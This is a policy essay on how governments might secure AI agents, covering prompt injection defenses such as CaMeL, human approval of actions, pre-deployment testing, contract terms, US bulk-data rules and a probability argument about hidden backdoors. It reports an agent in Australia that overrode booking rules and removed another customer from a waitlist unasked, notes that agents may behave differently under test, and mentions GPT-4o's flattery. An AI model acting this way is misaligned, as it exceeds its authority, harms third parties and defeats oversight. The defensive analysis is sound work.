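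In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that let Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, into its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. Google's researchers estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. Tokens that expired after each job would probably have given the attackers far less access.

An agent that logs in as its user is harder to restrict, because a mail service, for example, can't tell the two apart. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes giving each agent its own identity and linking that identity to the person the agent acts for. The mail service could then let an official delete messages but refuse the same request from the official's agent, and its log would show which of them had made the request.

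The draft leaves two difficult questions open. One is how to give an agent the minimum access it needs when nobody can fully predict its tasks. The other is how to classify information an agent has combined from several sources. For example, a tariff table, a travel plan and a list of meetings may each be harmless, but a summary of all three could reveal a country's negotiating position.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the draft, according to the programme entry for a November conference talk on the next steps (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Agencies can follow the general advice now, but they don't yet have a finished guide to putting it into practice.

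A tightly restricted agent can still be useful. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich tested a design called CaMeL, in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone, another reads the emails and documents but has no tools, and ordinary software checks where each piece of information may go. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. A planted email can still corrupt a summary, but it can't easily get a file sent to a stranger.

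### Human approval for consequential actions

Requiring a user's approval can prevent harm from an AI agent even when no attacker is involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that was asked to book gym classes. It changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it.

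The Australian Signals Directorate wants a person to approve actions where a mistake would cause serious harm, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent given that choice might decide that none do.

Too many requests for approval would defeat the purpose. If the trade official had to approve each of the 200 documents the agent opens in a day, at 15 seconds each, the official would spend 50 minutes a day on approvals and soon start approving requests without reading them. If only outgoing messages, deletions and code changes needed approval, there might be a dozen requests a day, and the official could spend a minute on each. Technical limits can also reduce the number of requests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its coding agent asked for permission 84 percent less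 often in internal use when it ran in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and websites it can reach.

A malicious agent program could show the official a harmless message for approval and send a different one, so the mail service should display the actual message and recipient. Approval does not stop a host from reading documents, because the agent sends them to the host before it proposes any action.

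### Testing before purchase and after each update

NIST notes that in the public hijacking competition, more capable models were not consistently better at resisting attacks. A ministry therefore has good reason to compare models before choosing one, rather than assume the most capable is the safest.

A single average score may also hide the most serious risks. CAISI suggests looking at each harmful task separately, since sending a stranger a harmless email does much less damage than running malware. When its staff tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacks written for a simulated office also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems. A ministry should therefore not assume it is safe just because an attacker has never seen its systems.

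Testing takes skilled people, but they can reuse one another's work. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing and extending a free set of tests, then published the improvements. The Australian Signals Directorate advises testing throughout an agent's development, with different tools and levels of access, because an agent that is safe with a calendar may be dangerous with a command line.

According to the guidance, agents may behave differently when they are being tested, and gaps in current methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A foreign host could also give testers one model and the ministry another. The ministry can make this harder by mixing test documents into its everyday work, where the host can't easily recognise them. These tests should reveal a general drop in quality, but they would probably miss a change that affected only questions about one trade negotiation.

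### Contract duties to give notice of changes

Even an honest supplier can make a model worse with an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's tests before the release had not prevented this. A customer with the right to advance notice and to keep the old version for a few weeks could run its own tests before switching.

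European banks already have some protection of this kind. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, their contracts for important computer services must require suppliers to report developments that could seriously affect the service. The contracts must also include a transition period that gives the bank time to move to another supplier.

Such contract terms may raise the price, and a customer that stays on an old version may miss a security fix. They also offer little protection against a government. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning, regardless of what its contracts promised. A hostile state could order a company to change a model and forbid it to tell anyone. The customer might be able to sue if it found out, but a lawsuit would not get its documents back.

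### Legal limits on bulk data transfers

The US Justice Department's Data Security Program, which took effect in April 2025, restricts transfers of data rather than banning a product. The department's *Data Security* describes the rules as "what are effectively export controls" on certain information about Americans. They apply to transactions that make this information accessible to six countries (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela) or to people and companies with specified ties to them.

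The amount that counts as bulk depends on how sensitive the information is. According to the Justice Department's *Data Security Program* FAQ (2025), the threshold is 100 people for genomic data, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric data, and 10,000 for health or financial records. Totals accumulate over 12 months, and encrypted or anonymised records count too.

An American hospital group that wanted to use DeepSeek's paid interface to summarise the records of 10,000 patients would have to meet government security requirements. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *How Existing Security Frameworks Can Help Meeting Bulk Data Rule Security Requirements* mentions refusing connections by default and fixing, within 45 days, software flaws that hackers are known to exploit. The group would also have to protect the data itself, for example by masking or encrypting it. Since DeepSeek has to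 decrypt text to process it, the group would probably have to remove or disguise the health information before sending the records. In practice, this comes close to a ban on sending DeepSeek readable patient records in bulk.

The hospital couldn't substitute its own safeguards, however good. The rule, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), gives an example of a company that breaks the law by doing this. It also requires companies to have an independent audit every year and keep records for ten years. Law360's *DOJ Poised to Pounce on Data Security Violators* puts the maximum criminal penalty at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The programme's effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the transfers that companies decided not to make.

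The rule generally doesn't cover transactions between Americans, so the hospital could send the same records to an American company that ran DeepSeek's weights. This fits the threat well, because DeepSeek would never receive the records. A provision on unlisted countries is harder to defend. In another of the rule's examples, an American company stores genomic data with a cloud company from an unlisted country, and the cloud company then hires people living in a listed country to manage the database. This is legal as long as the American company did not arrange it to evade the rule.

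The programme exempts official government business, so it would not protect the trade official's documents if the official worked for the US government. Without that exemption, it would still miss most of the important information in them, because a negotiating position is not personal data and the programme does not cover names linked only to email addresses and phone numbers.

### Should rules depend on properties or origin?

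The Justice Department's rule depends on both the kind of data and the country that might get it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is based almost entirely on an agent's properties, such as what it can reach and whether someone can undo its actions. The guidance names no hostile country, although its advice to take components only from "trusted sources" leaves room to consider a supplier's nationality.

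The main argument for rules based on a product's properties is that they cover dangerous domestic products and permit safe foreign ones. A limit on what agents may do without approval applies equally to American and Chinese agents. A minimum score on tests of resistance to hijacking could admit the better Chinese models and exclude the weaker American ones.

Mainland Chinese agencies reportedly told their staff not to install OpenClaw, while Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office advised users to isolate it, protect its passwords and check where its add-ons came from. The Standard adds that Hong Kong's government departments must assess the risks before they install any software. This lets a department with a good use for OpenClaw keep it, but relies on each department to assess it competently.

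Supporters of rules based on origin reply that a government can't verify a product's properties if a hostile state can change the product or hide how it behaves. The Commerce Department made a similar argument when it rejected Kaspersky's proposed safeguards. British inspectors could not be sure that the Huawei code they read was the code in use, and American officials doubted that Oracle could detect violations of the TikTok plan. AI models are even harder to inspect than these products.

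A simple calculation shows why origin may still matter after a test. Let *p* be the chance that a developer planted a backdoor, and *d* the chance that the test would find it. If the test finds nothing, the chance that there is a backdoor anyway is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose officials put *p*, the chance of a backdoor, at 1 in 100 for a developer in a hostile state and 1 in 10,000 for one in an allied country. If the test finds half of all backdoors, a clean result lowers these chances only to about 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000. If it finds 99.9 percent, they fall to about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and a ministry could reasonably ignore both for most work. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But current tests for subtle backdoors are probably much closer to the weak test, so the developer's nationality is still relevant after a clean result.

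The reply works well against testing and contract duties, because testing requires the ministry to understand the model and a contract requires the supplier to be honest. It is much weaker against controls that the ministry runs itself. A firewall that blocks every connection will stop a model from sending files, whether the model was sabotaged or just badly made. The ministry does have to verify the firewall, but it is able to do that.

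A rule based on properties could also cover who can change a product or read its data. It might, for instance, bar outside companies from hosting a model that handles confidential documents. This would exclude DeepSeek's service without naming China, but it would also exclude the leading American services. To keep using those, a government would have to decide which companies and legal systems it trusted, and would then be considering origin again.

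### The official's agent under both kinds of rule

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data. The official's agent, which can use a mailbox, shared files and a code repository, would probably not meet this recommendation, whoever made it. In this case the guidance is stricter than a ban on Chinese products, which would let the official connect the same accounts to an American agent. The ministry might start with an agent that can read only published trade statistics and add access as it learns how the agent behaves.

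If the ministry decides that it needs the full agent, a ban adds the most protection when the developer in a hostile state would also host it. Even if the ministry made the agent's credentials expire sooner, approved every outgoing message and blocked every other connection, 400,000 tokens of documents would still reach the developer each day. Removing names from the documents first would not make a negotiating position any less useful to a rival. The ministry can close this route only by keeping the documents from that host, and a ban does so in a way that officials can easily understand and network staff can enforce.

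A ban on an agent program from a hostile state can also add protection. The program holds the credentials, and it may run the approval screen and write the log, so a malicious update could defeat several controls at once. The ministry could move those jobs to separate software, but buying a different agent program would usually be easier.

A ban adds much less if the ministry runs foreign weights on its own server, with no outbound connections and read-only tools, because the main remaining danger is that the model will mislead the official or suggest flawed code. The official can check summaries of published statistics against the originals. Software for customs systems is a harder case, because one well-hidden flaw could give an attacker access for years. A ban on weights from a hostile state offers some protection there that review and testing may not, provided the replacement model writes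 code that is at least as secure.

A ban helps against hijacking only if the replacement agent resists attacks better than the banned one, and the ministry would still need the same limits on tools and outgoing messages.
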